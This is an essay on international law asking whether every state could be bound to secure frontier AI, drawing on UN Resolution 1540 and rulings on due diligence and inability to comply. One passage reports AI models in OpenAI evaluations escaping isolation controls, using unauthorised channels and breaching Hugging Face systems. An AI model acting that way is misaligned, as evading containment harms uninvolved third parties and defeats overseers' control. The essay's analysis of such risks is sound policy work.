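# Binding every state to secure frontier AI, and the capacity to comply

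## What the question is and why it has arisen

A universal duty to secure frontier AI would be a rule of international law obliging every state to adopt and enforce domestic controls on the most capable AI systems, even if it had not agreed to the rule by treaty. No such rule exists as of December 2026. The nearest precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of private hands. Whether a similar duty could work for AI depends partly on who may impose it and partly on whether states could carry it out.

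Requiring every state to secure frontier AI is appealing because it would leave no unregulated territory. If only forty states control dangerous AI, a thief or a careless company can operate from one of the others. But most governments have no AI regulator, no staff who could test a frontier model, and no prosecutors who have handled a case about one, and passing a law would not provide any of these.

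Governments seem aware of the problem. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This suggests that governments see the problem but doesn't prove it, because "capacity" in UN talks covers chips, skills and access to the technology as well as the ability to regulate it. Still, a government that asked for help and received a new security obligation might fairly feel misheard.

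### Models, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The category changes as models improve, so a law that defines it by today's standard will soon cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains them as the values that scale the signals between artificial neurons and so determine how an input becomes an output. The weights are a file, which matters for security because anyone who copies it and has the hardware to run it has the model, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and no later security rule can recover those copies.

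Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models, is much harder to move or hide, and most of it is in two countries. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for the estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%.

Because two states hold nine-tenths of the large machines, the next frontier model will probably come from one of them. Binding only those two would be far simpler than binding the other 190 or so as well, and for the training of frontier models it might well be enough. But the concentration of compute is a poor guide to where a stolen copy will end up, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, and using one through the internet takes almost none.

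### Three dangers

The first danger is theft of a model's weights. Suppose an employee copies the weights in one country, puts them on rented servers in a second and sells access to customers in a third. The first country can require the developer to guard its systems, and can prosecute the employee if it catches him. But to stop the servers and the sales, the other two countries need laws and people to enforce them.

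A non-state actor is a person or group, including a company, not acting under the lawful authority of a state. Such actors may be able to misuse a dangerous model without stealing it, through an ordinary subscription or an open-weight download. Such misuse became a concrete worry for the US government in April 2026, when the developer Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. On 12 June, CSIS recounts, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another model, Fable. A developer state, meaning a state in whose territory companies train frontier models, can therefore act quickly and alone while a company still controls the model. It cannot block access this way once the weights are outside the company's control.

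The third danger is an AI agent acting outside its authorised scope. An agent is a model with access to tools, which let it run code, send messages and carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. A developer's system may do things that nobody asked for, even without a thief or a malicious user. Criminal law is poorly suited to this case because it usually requires a person with a guilty intention.

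It is also the danger with the best-documented recent example. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

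Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first preparatory activity to May, the main part of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account on another, unnamed service.

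Much of this rests on OpenAI's own account, although the company brought in outsiders. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike had helped check what the models did inside the networks, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

The Hugging Face breach is mixed evidence for a universal duty. Hugging Face and the other victims had no part in the test and no way to supervise it, yet the harm reached them over a network that crosses organisational boundaries and would cross national ones just as easily. That is a good reason to want somebody other than the developer setting the rules. But OpenAI is among the richest and most expert AI companies, and it had both the monitoring tool and the alert. The failure was in the decision that followed. A duty on the developer's state to regulate its own laboratories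 would have addressed this incident directly. Extending that duty to every state requires a further premise, that comparable systems will soon run in many more places, under people with less money and less skill. The premise is plausible, given open-weight models and the possibility of theft, but the breach does not establish it.

### How international law reaches a company

International law applies mainly to states. A state can become bound by consenting to a treaty or through custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. UN members have also agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. General Assembly resolutions on matters of this kind, on which all 193 members can vote, are only recommendations.

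A state that signs a treaty needing ratification signals its support and, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of the AI treaty discussed below, places signing somewhere between a gesture for show and a binding commitment, which seems right.

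An international duty to legislate ordinarily binds states, not companies or hackers. Each state must then regulate the people and companies within its reach by creating a criminal offence, requiring a licence, sending inspectors or imposing fines. The duty can fail because a state never came under it, or because the state passed a statute but had nobody to apply it.

### The rules that exist

The most demanding rules on frontier AI come from a few legislatures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware behind them from attack. A Code of Practice describes how developers can show that they comply. In the United States, California enacted S.B. 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since approved S.B. 315.

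CSIS compared nine frameworks, a mix of enacted laws, unpassed bills and voluntary schemes. It found that all nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take measures against the risks they find. Nearly all also call for protecting weights and systems against unauthorised access. Someone drafting a worldwide duty could copy much of this.

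The laws differ more over whom and what they cover. S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act impose obligations only on developers. California's earlier S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered compute providers. Covering them matters for preventing theft, because a company that only houses the machines may also be housing the model weights. The US bills set a high threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 to 100 deaths (depending on the bill) or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU counts a wider set of harms. Illinois requires independent third-party evaluation, while California leaves it optional.

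The US federal government has relied mostly on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The United States, which has three-quarters of the large-scale compute, therefore leaves developers' general security duties to its individual states, with export controls as the main federal exception.

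Large markets can partly regulate commercial AI developers abroad, since a developer that wants European customers has to follow European law. But this leverage doesn't extend to a group that has stolen a model and sells nothing in Europe, and it places no obligation on the government of the country where that group operates.

A treaty could create such an obligation, and one on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. In form, the convention imposes a duty to legislate about AI. Article 1 requires each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention, and to grade them by the severity and probability of harm (Council of Europe, 2024).

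The Council of Europe's AI convention does not yet fully bind anyone. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but China had not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states.

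Even in force, the convention would be an odd tool for securing frontier models. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Article 3 narrows it considerably:

- Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies they may either apply its principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have declared that they will do the former, Ukraine the latter.
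- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence falls outside it altogether.
- It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Of these exclusions, the one for research is the most awkward for security. Weights are worth stealing before release, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased one under test. A security duty ought to apply before anything has gone wrong. A lawyer could argue that the exception for testing applies because breaking into other people's accounts interferes with their privacy, but that would cover the incident only indirectly and after the fact.

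The General Assembly is the only body in this survey that includes every UN member. It adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024 (王, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, 2026). In July of that year, 140 states backed a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI (Vedomosti, *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, 2026). A later resolution, 79/325, set up the Global Dialogue. The UN Human Rights Council has urged states to consider human rights when they regulate AI (Swissinfo, *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*). All of these resolutions either make recommendations or create forums for discussion. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons in which states still disagree about whether any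 new instrument should be legally binding. It also finds that many of the wider UN conversations about AI and security remain exploratory.

The latest vote suggests that consensus has become harder to reach even on non-binding texts. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN, while Russian outlets report 42. The draft goes to the full Assembly in December. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), it excludes military uses, and its sponsors want to give developing countries wider access to AI and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it. Those aims are in tension with a duty that would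 first require states to restrict access to the most valuable model weights.

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU objected that it pre-empted a separate UN process on digital policy. Zambia abstained, pointing out that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027.

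## What a duty to legislate requires, and whether inability excuses a state

Zambia complained about the cost of taking part in a conference. A duty to legislate would cost far more, and how much more depends on its wording. Resolution 1540 is the best text to study because the Security Council addressed it to every state. It also aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, which requires tools that AI security would need, including criminal law, guarded sites and export controls.

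### The paragraphs of Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) on 28 April under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to take binding measures against threats to peace. The resolution has twelve numbered operative paragraphs. In paragraphs 1 to 3, the Council "decides" that all states "shall" do certain things. In most of the others, it "calls upon" or "invites" states to act, which is ordinarily the language of recommendation.

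Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A government complies by withholding support, which requires no staff or money.

Paragraph 2 contains the duty to legislate. Every state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of those things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, and people who provide assistance or finance. Oddly, the paragraph does not mention penalties, which appear only in the later clause on export controls, where they may be "criminal or civil". A state could argue that a prohibition without penalties is enough, but it would struggle to call such a law effective, and its police would have nothing to enforce.

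Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". These must include:

- accounting for such items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection, which in practice means things like locks, fences and guards;
- border controls and policing to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering;
- controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the finance and transport services behind them, and on who finally uses the goods.

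States must "develop and maintain" these controls and "review" the ones on exports, so the duty is ongoing. It also extends to "related materials", which are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone design, make or use such weapons and that are covered by a multilateral treaty or arrangement or a national control list. Some of these are ordinary industrial goods that may pass through the ports of a country with no reactor or chemical plant.

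Paragraph 4 sets up the 1540 Committee, the Council body that monitors the resolution, and "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months. Sources disagree about whether states must report. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a disarmament group's account, says they must. So does WTO's *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, a chapter that the UN's Security Council Affairs Division reviewed, although it relies on later resolutions as well as the original. The 2004 text suggests that reporting is only requested, because in a single sentence the Council "decides" to create the committee but "calls upon" states to report, and it presumably chose the two verbs on purpose. On that text alone, a state that never reports has probably not broken a duty, though it will find it harder to show that it obeyed paragraphs 2 and 3.

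Paragraph 5 protects existing arrangements: nothing in the resolution alters what states owe under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Paragraph 7 is the only one about capacity. In it the Council recognises that some states may need assistance because they lack legal and regulatory infrastructure, experience of implementation, or resources, and invites states "in a position to do so" to offer it in response to specific requests. The Council therefore bound some governments knowing that they could not do everything it required. Paragraph 7 does not oblige any state to help, and the duties in paragraphs 1 to 3 apply whether or not a state has received help.

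### What "appropriate" and "effective" leave open

The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3. The Council defined three terms for the resolution, but did not define "appropriate" or "effective".

The word "appropriate" lets each government choose how to comply. It may pass a new statute or amend existing ones, and paragraph 2 leaves the route to its "national procedures". According to the WTO chapter, neither the resolution nor the 1540 Committee prescribes a control list, and each state may adopt whatever list of materials, agents and technology it considers appropriate. That is a lot of freedom, because customs officers use the list to decide what to stop. The word "effective" limits this freedom, because a law that nobody applies does not satisfy the paragraph.

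The word "appropriate" could mean appropriate to the risk or to the state's means, and a poor state's duty depends on which. Suppose two countries have equally busy ports and one is ten times as rich as the other. Under the first reading they owe the same level of inspection, while under the second the poorer country owes less. The first reading fits the text better, because paragraph 7 covers lack of resources separately and provides for assistance. If poverty already reduced the duty, poor states would have less need of help in fulfilling it. The best evidence for the second reading is that paragraph 4 accepts reports on steps that states "intend to take". The Council evidently expected some states to comply late, but allowing them more time does not lower the standard they must eventually meet.

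No one routinely rules on whether a state's law is effective. The 1540 Committee keeps an implementation matrix, a table of the measures each state has adopted, which its experts compile mainly from the state's own reports. According to the WTO chapter, the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A government can therefore wrongly believe for years that its law is effective.

Some states disliked this vagueness. Reaching Critical Will reports that in a Council debate in February 2007, Cuba objected to "deliberately ambiguous provisions" that might allow action undermining the Charter. Cuba's concern was reasonable, since a powerful state can read "effective" strictly when it wants a pretext for such action. But the vagueness also helps small states, because it leaves them room to write a law they could carry out.

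### The stricter text of 2001

Less than three years earlier, the UN Security Council had adopted *Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001) on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. That resolution also rests on Chapter VII and tells all states what they "shall" do, but it is much more specific about how.

Governments must "criminalize" the wilful provision or collection of funds for terrorist acts and freeze "without delay" the assets of people who commit or facilitate such acts. They must ensure that anyone who takes part is brought to justice, and make terrorist acts serious criminal offences with punishments that reflect their seriousness. The word "appropriate" does not qualify any of these duties. But the Council did not define terrorism, so each government still had great latitude over whom to prosecute.

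The reporting clause in Resolution 1373 "calls upon" states to report, as the one in Resolution 1540 does, but it allows only 90 days for the first report and then follows a timetable that a committee proposes. Resolution 1373 has no counterpart to paragraph 7 of Resolution 1540. It mentions assistance only when it refers to help between states in criminal investigations and expert advice for the committee. The duty to freeze assets without delay was the same for a finance ministry with four officials as for the US Treasury.

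The two texts show a tradeoff in drafting a duty about AI. A specific duty is easy to copy into a statute and easy to check, but it dates quickly, which is a serious drawback for rules on frontier AI. A duty framed like Resolution 1540 can outlast several generations of models, but it leads to endless argument about whether anyone has complied.

### Duties of result, duties of conduct and due diligence

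Whether a failure counts as a breach depends on the kind of duty. An obligation of result requires a state to achieve an outcome, and a state that doesn't achieve it is in breach however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires the state to act in a certain way. When the danger comes from private actors, the standard is often due diligence, which means the state must make reasonable efforts to prevent the harm but is not responsible for harm that happens despite those efforts.

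Most general writing about breach starts from the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty. The Commission described them as a mixture of codification and progressive development, meaning that they partly record existing law and partly propose new law. They apply to international obligations of every kind, and under them an omission can be a wrongful act. A state can therefore be responsible for failing to pass a required law, just as it can for doing something forbidden.

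*State responsibility* (2001), the edited version of the Commission's commentary, describes two rulings of the European Court of Human Rights that illustrate the distinction between duties of conduct and duties of result. In a case against Austria, the court held that a government must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that they will, which makes this a duty of conduct. In *Colozza v. Italy*, an Italian court had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he had received no actual notice of. The European Court treated his right to a fair hearing as a duty of result, but still examined what more Italy could have done for him. The Commission concluded that the distinction can help in finding a breach but did not decide *Colozza*, and it attached no specific consequences to the distinction in the articles.

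The closest judicial discussion of a duty to legislate concerns deep seabed mining. Companies may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the sponsor to ensure that they follow the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted this duty in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It held that the sponsor must deploy adequate means and make its best possible efforts, but need not guarantee compliance in every case. The Chamber reasoned, sensibly, that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but unsatisfactory to let the state disclaim all responsibility for private conduct.

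The Chamber also relied on the *Pulp Mills* judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a dispute about pollution of the River Uruguay. The Court had classified a duty to adopt and enforce regulatory measures as a duty of conduct. It said that due diligence requires not only adopting rules but also "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and monitoring of both public and private operators.

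Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, which requires states to "adopt and enforce" laws, fits this description closely. Enforcement is a matter of degree, so a court would ask whether the state had made reasonable efforts. But a statute either exists or does not, so a government that had gone twenty years without one would gain little by telling a court that it had tried. It also could not blame its parliament for voting the bill down, because the Commission treats the legislature as an organ of the state like any other.

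The level of diligence required can change. The Chamber thought that measures once good enough may become inadequate as scientific or technical knowledge grows. It also thought that riskier activities call for stricter care, so exploring for minerals requires more than prospecting, and extraction more than exploring. Even when the science is unsettled, it added, due diligence requires a state to take precautions if there are plausible indications of a risk. An AI duty of this kind would probably be no less demanding, since knowledge about AI changes quickly and nearly all the serious risks are still in dispute.

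A state can breach a duty to legislate before any theft occurs. Under the Commission's Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so a careless government that had only a duty to prevent the theft of dangerous technology would not be in breach until a theft succeeded. Under a duty to legislate, the state is in breach if it hasn't enacted the law by the time it should have, whether or not anything has been stolen, and the breach presumably continues for as long as the law is missing. *State responsibility* lists the opposite fault, keeping an incompatible law in force, among its examples of a continuing wrong.

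According to a footnote in the same commentary, a state that breaches a duty to prevent certain information from being published may not be in continuing breach, since publication defeats the point of the obligation. Much the same reasoning applies to a duty to prevent model weights from leaking.

### Force majeure and necessity

A state that lacks the means to comply can argue that it never broke the duty, because the duty required only what it could reasonably do. Alternatively, it can concede that it failed to comply and plead an excuse, which is much harder.

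Force majeure is the excuse that most resembles a claim of inability. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made performance "materially impossible". The plea fails if the state caused the situation or had accepted the risk. It excuses the state only while performance remains impossible.

The commentary's examples of force majeure are earthquakes, floods, drought, an insurrection that takes part of the territory, and devastation by a foreign army. It expressly excludes cases where a political or economic crisis has made performance more difficult, and cases that result from the state's own neglect. Tribunals have been about as strict. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, France had removed two of its agents from a Pacific island where it had agreed with New Zealand to keep them for three years.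 The tribunal held that force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility" and that it is not enough for an obligation to become more burdensome. Burundi lost a similar plea against a Libyan investment company because the supposed impossibility resulted from its own unilateral decision. One plea succeeded where the Greek government could not return a lighthouse it had requisitioned from a French company in 1915, because enemy action had destroyed it.

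Lack of money rarely excuses a state from an obligation. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, rejected the plea in two loan disputes in 1929, and a tribunal rejected it in the *Russian Indemnity* case in 1912 because payment of the debt was not materially impossible. But the ICJ later recalled that states at the conference that drafted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had accepted that serious financial difficulties could excuse non-payment if they made certain payments impossible, though they would not end the treaty. A bankrupt government can therefore argue that it is unable to pay, but few governments are too poor to pass a statute.

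A chronic shortage of staff fits the definition of force majeure badly. It is neither an irresistible force nor an event, and it can hardly count as unforeseen when the Council anticipated it in paragraph 7. That paragraph was written out of consideration for weak states, but it makes their best-known excuse harder to use.

Article 25, on necessity, covers a government that could comply but would have to sacrifice something vital to do so. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the government owes the obligation or of the international community. During an epidemic, a government might send its customs officers to staff clinics for a month and plead necessity. The preamble would still make that plea harder to sustain, because in it the Council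 affirms that the spread of these weapons is a threat to international peace.

A plea that defeats a neighbouring state's claim for compensation might still not stop the Council from demanding the missing law. Article 59 leaves UN action under the Charter unaffected, and the International Law Commission explains that the consequences an organisation attaches to wrongful conduct depend on its founding treaty.

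### What courts have made of capacity

Because the excuses are so narrow, a weak state does better to argue about what the duty requires. Three decisions are relevant to that argument, but not all of them favour the state.

The ICJ's judgment of 26 February 2007 arose from the genocide at Srebrenica. Bosnia and Herzegovina had sued over events in its own territory, and Serbia was the only remaining respondent by the date of judgment, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). The Genocide Convention obliges parties to prevent genocide. According to Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes*, the Court read this as a duty of conduct, under which a state must take all measures reasonably available to it and breaches the duty only if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power. Serbia breached this duty because it was close enough to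 the Bosnian Serbs to influence them and had not used that influence.

This ruling makes capacity part of the duty itself. The Court tied responsibility to a state's capacity to influence events effectively, even beyond its borders, so a state with little influence owes less than a powerful one. But a state cannot excuse inaction by proving that its best efforts would have failed. A government with only one inspector must still use him, even if he would have found nothing. Whether a state's efforts would have succeeded did matter to the remedy. Because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre, the Court awarded no compensation for it and only declared the breach.

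The Seabed Disputes Chamber was tougher on poor states, holding all sponsoring states, developed or developing, to the same high standard of due diligence. It worried that mining companies from rich countries would otherwise set up in poor ones to get lighter supervision. The same worry applies to AI, since a company could place its data centres in whichever country supervised them least.

ITLOS did not hold all states to exactly the same standard. The seabed regulations adopt Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states apply precaution "according to their capabilities", and ITLOS accepted that these words allow the precautionary approach to differ from state to state. Since the Chamber also counted precaution as part of due diligence in general, this allowance for capability may extend beyond the regulations. There is also good reason not to apply the strict part of the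 ruling directly to Resolution 1540. A state chooses to sponsor a mining company and can decline if it cannot supervise one, whereas no state was given that choice when the resolution was adopted in 2004. The seabed analogy therefore fits a country that seeks AI data centres for the investment better than one that has none.

The ICJ's climate opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the General Assembly, gives more weight to a state's means. The Court was unanimous, according to the American Society of International Law. Parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that a state may still be in breach if it regulates private actors inadequately. Poverty may reduce how much regulation a state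 owes, but it does not excuse having none.

Much of the difference between the seabed and climate rulings is due to drafting. The Paris Agreement and Principle 15 expressly refer to capabilities, but Resolution 1540 does not. A poor state would have to argue that the word "appropriate" makes its duty depend on its capacity. The textual argument from paragraph 7 counts against that reading, while the Bosnia judgment helps it, having taken capacity into account under a treaty that never mentions it. The state's argument seems respectable for paragraph 3, where the work is continuous and costly. It seems weak for the statute in paragraph 2, because almost any functioning government can pass one. None of the three decisions concerned a Council resolution, so all of this is argument by analogy. Anyone drafting an AI duty could avoid the dispute by stating whether capabilities count.

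### A state with twelve lawyers

A hypothetical country has twelve government lawyers, who also handle the budget, criminal appeals and land disputes. It has no nuclear industry, but it has one container port, one hospital laboratory that keeps dangerous cultures, and a few firms that import chemicals. Having no reactor saves it a good deal of work, but the resolution also covers chemical and biological weapons, and goods in transit.

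| Paragraph of Resolution 1540 | What the lawyers can do on paper | What needs people every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no support for non-state actors | Nothing to draft | Nothing beyond restraint |
| 2: prohibition | Draft the statute and its penalties | Police and a prosecutor, when a case arises |
| 3(a) and (b): accounting and physical protection | Write rules for the laboratory and chemical stores | Someone to inspect both |
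| 3(c): borders and policing | Give officers powers to search and seize | Customs staff who can recognise a suspicious cargo |
| 3(d): export and transit controls | Write a licensing law and adopt a control list | A licensing officer, technical advice, revisions of the list |
| 4: report | Write the first report | Further reports, if it agrees to give them |

Only paragraph 1 requires no resources. A country where nobody has tried to build such a weapon can come close to satisfying paragraph 2 by passing a statute, because it has little to enforce. According to the WTO chapter, several international bodies have already published lists of sensitive goods, and the country may adopt one. Enforcing the list is harder. Someone at the port must know that a particular pump is on the list, and someone must still know this after the officer who took the training course has left for a better job.

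Even writing the report takes a lawyer away from other work. In the 2007 debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, five governments, including Peru's and El Salvador's, complained that reporting burdens small countries. New Zealand, speaking for the Pacific Island Forum, said that such countries needed help with capacity and resources. The law is fairly lenient on this point, because the report is a request rather than an obligation under the 2004 text.

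Now suppose that things go wrong, and the government pleads that it could not have done better.

A state that has passed no statute after ten years cannot plead force majeure because its lawyers were busy, since a heavy workload makes performance harder but not impossible. The plea also fails if a finance minister abolishes the licensing post to save money, because an economic crisis is not force majeure and the minister's own decision caused the gap.

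If a cyclone has wrecked the port and the customs house, the plea succeeds for as long as the wreckage prevents inspection. It also succeeds if rebels hold the port, since the Commission gives loss of territory to an insurrection as an example. Neither event would excuse the country for lacking a statute it should have had years before.

In the ordinary case, which is also the hard one, the statute exists, but only two customs officers work the port, and a shipment of listed pumps goes through because neither recognised it. Inability can be a proper legal answer here, but it bears on whether there was a breach at all. The government would argue that it owed reasonable efforts for a country of its size and had made them. A court would want to know what the officers had been taught, whether anyone had updated the list, and whether the state had been warned. If a foreign government had telephoned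 with the name of the ship and nobody had gone to look, the size of the customs service would hardly matter, because the state could have opened a container.

The easiest evidence for the government to produce would be a letter asking for help. In paragraph 7, the Council invites help in response to "specific requests", so a state that asked for a trained inspector and never got one can show that it did what it could with what it had. A state that never asked will find this harder to claim. Donors who ignored the letter have not breached any obligation, because the Council only invited them to help.

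## Who could bind every state

The fifteen members of the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, and it bound the other UN members without their separate agreement because they had joined the UN. No other body can impose a duty on nearly every government with one vote, so anyone who wants a universal duty to secure frontier AI has to ask whether the Council could do this again.

The argument that it could has three premises:

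1. Some of the risk from frontier AI is a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter.
2. The Council may answer a general threat with general rules, and need not wait for a particular crisis.
3. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out what the Council decides.

If these hold, the Council could order every member to adopt AI security laws. Such an order would be a legislative resolution, which sets general rules for all states and is not limited to one crisis. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Ahlström tested the 2004 resolution against the same Charter articles, and most of his reasoning also applies to AI.

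### AI as a threat to the peace

Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists and then decides what to do about it. The Charter does not define such a threat, and in practice one exists if enough Council members vote that it does. The General Assembly defined aggression in 1974 but has never defined a threat to the peace, and Ahlström notes that lawyers allow the Council "considerable discretion" in deciding what counts as one.

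They still need a plausible basis, and in 2004 they already had one. The Council had called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace and security in a 1992 statement, and again in 1998 after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. It has no comparable history with AI.

According to Ahlström, the reasoning behind those statements was that the more states have the weapons, the greater the risk of use. Similarly, each copy of a dangerous model outside its developer's control adds a chance of misuse. But models also help defenders, whereas nobody argued in 2004 that wider access to nerve agents would make anyone safer. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council in September 2026 that his company had defended itself with AI and that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*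 (2026) reports.

The Security Council can find a threat to the peace without a weapon or a culprit, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola outbreak in Africa. It acted within a month of a request for coordinated action, according to Wang (2025) in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, although it imposed no general duty on states to legislate. This precedent would help with AI agents that act outside their authorised scope, since there may be no culprit in those cases either.

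The AI risk that fits Article 39 most easily is a private group using a model to make a biological weapon, because the Council has already classed the spread of such weapons as a threat. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested at the September meeting that the Council create "narrow" agreements every state could support, such as a ban on using AI for this purpose. This is a sensible place to seek agreement, but the ban would add little law because Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use. A new resolution would change much only if it covered the models themselves, including who guards them and who may run them, but the connection between those matters and a threat is less direct.

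Council members have also heard conflicting expert advice. In December 2024, Ecuador's foreign minister warned that access to AI by terrorist and criminal groups "poses a threat to international security", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). At the same meeting Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. Since then, an AI system has broken into an outside company. By September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was telling the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If the Council wanted to find a threat to the peace, it could now point to enough evidence.

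### General rules for a general threat

Most of the legal dispute is about whether the Council may legislate at all. Before 2001 it had mainly used Chapter VII against a particular threat in a particular situation, for example by imposing sanctions on one government. Some lawyers, including Matthew Happold, argue that Chapter VII permits nothing else. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice and not from the wording of Article 39, and he seems right about the wording.

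Article 41 lists measures short of force, such as interrupting economic relations, but the list is not exhaustive. Ahlström also relies on the *Tadić* decision of 1995, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia upheld the Council's power to create it. *Tadić* supports a broad reading of "measures", since Article 41 does not mention courts. But creating a court for one war is a much narrower act than making law for every state, and the tribunal was ruling on the legality of its own creation.

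Articles 11 and 26 of the Charter also provide grounds for objecting to a binding resolution. They only let the Assembly and the Council make recommendations on regulating armaments, and the ICJ held in its *Nicaragua* judgment that states are bound only by limits on arms that they have accepted. This objection would hardly apply to an AI resolution that treated frontier models as commercial software that needs safekeeping. But the easiest way to show that a model threatens the peace is to compare it with a weapon, and that comparison makes the objection easier to raise.

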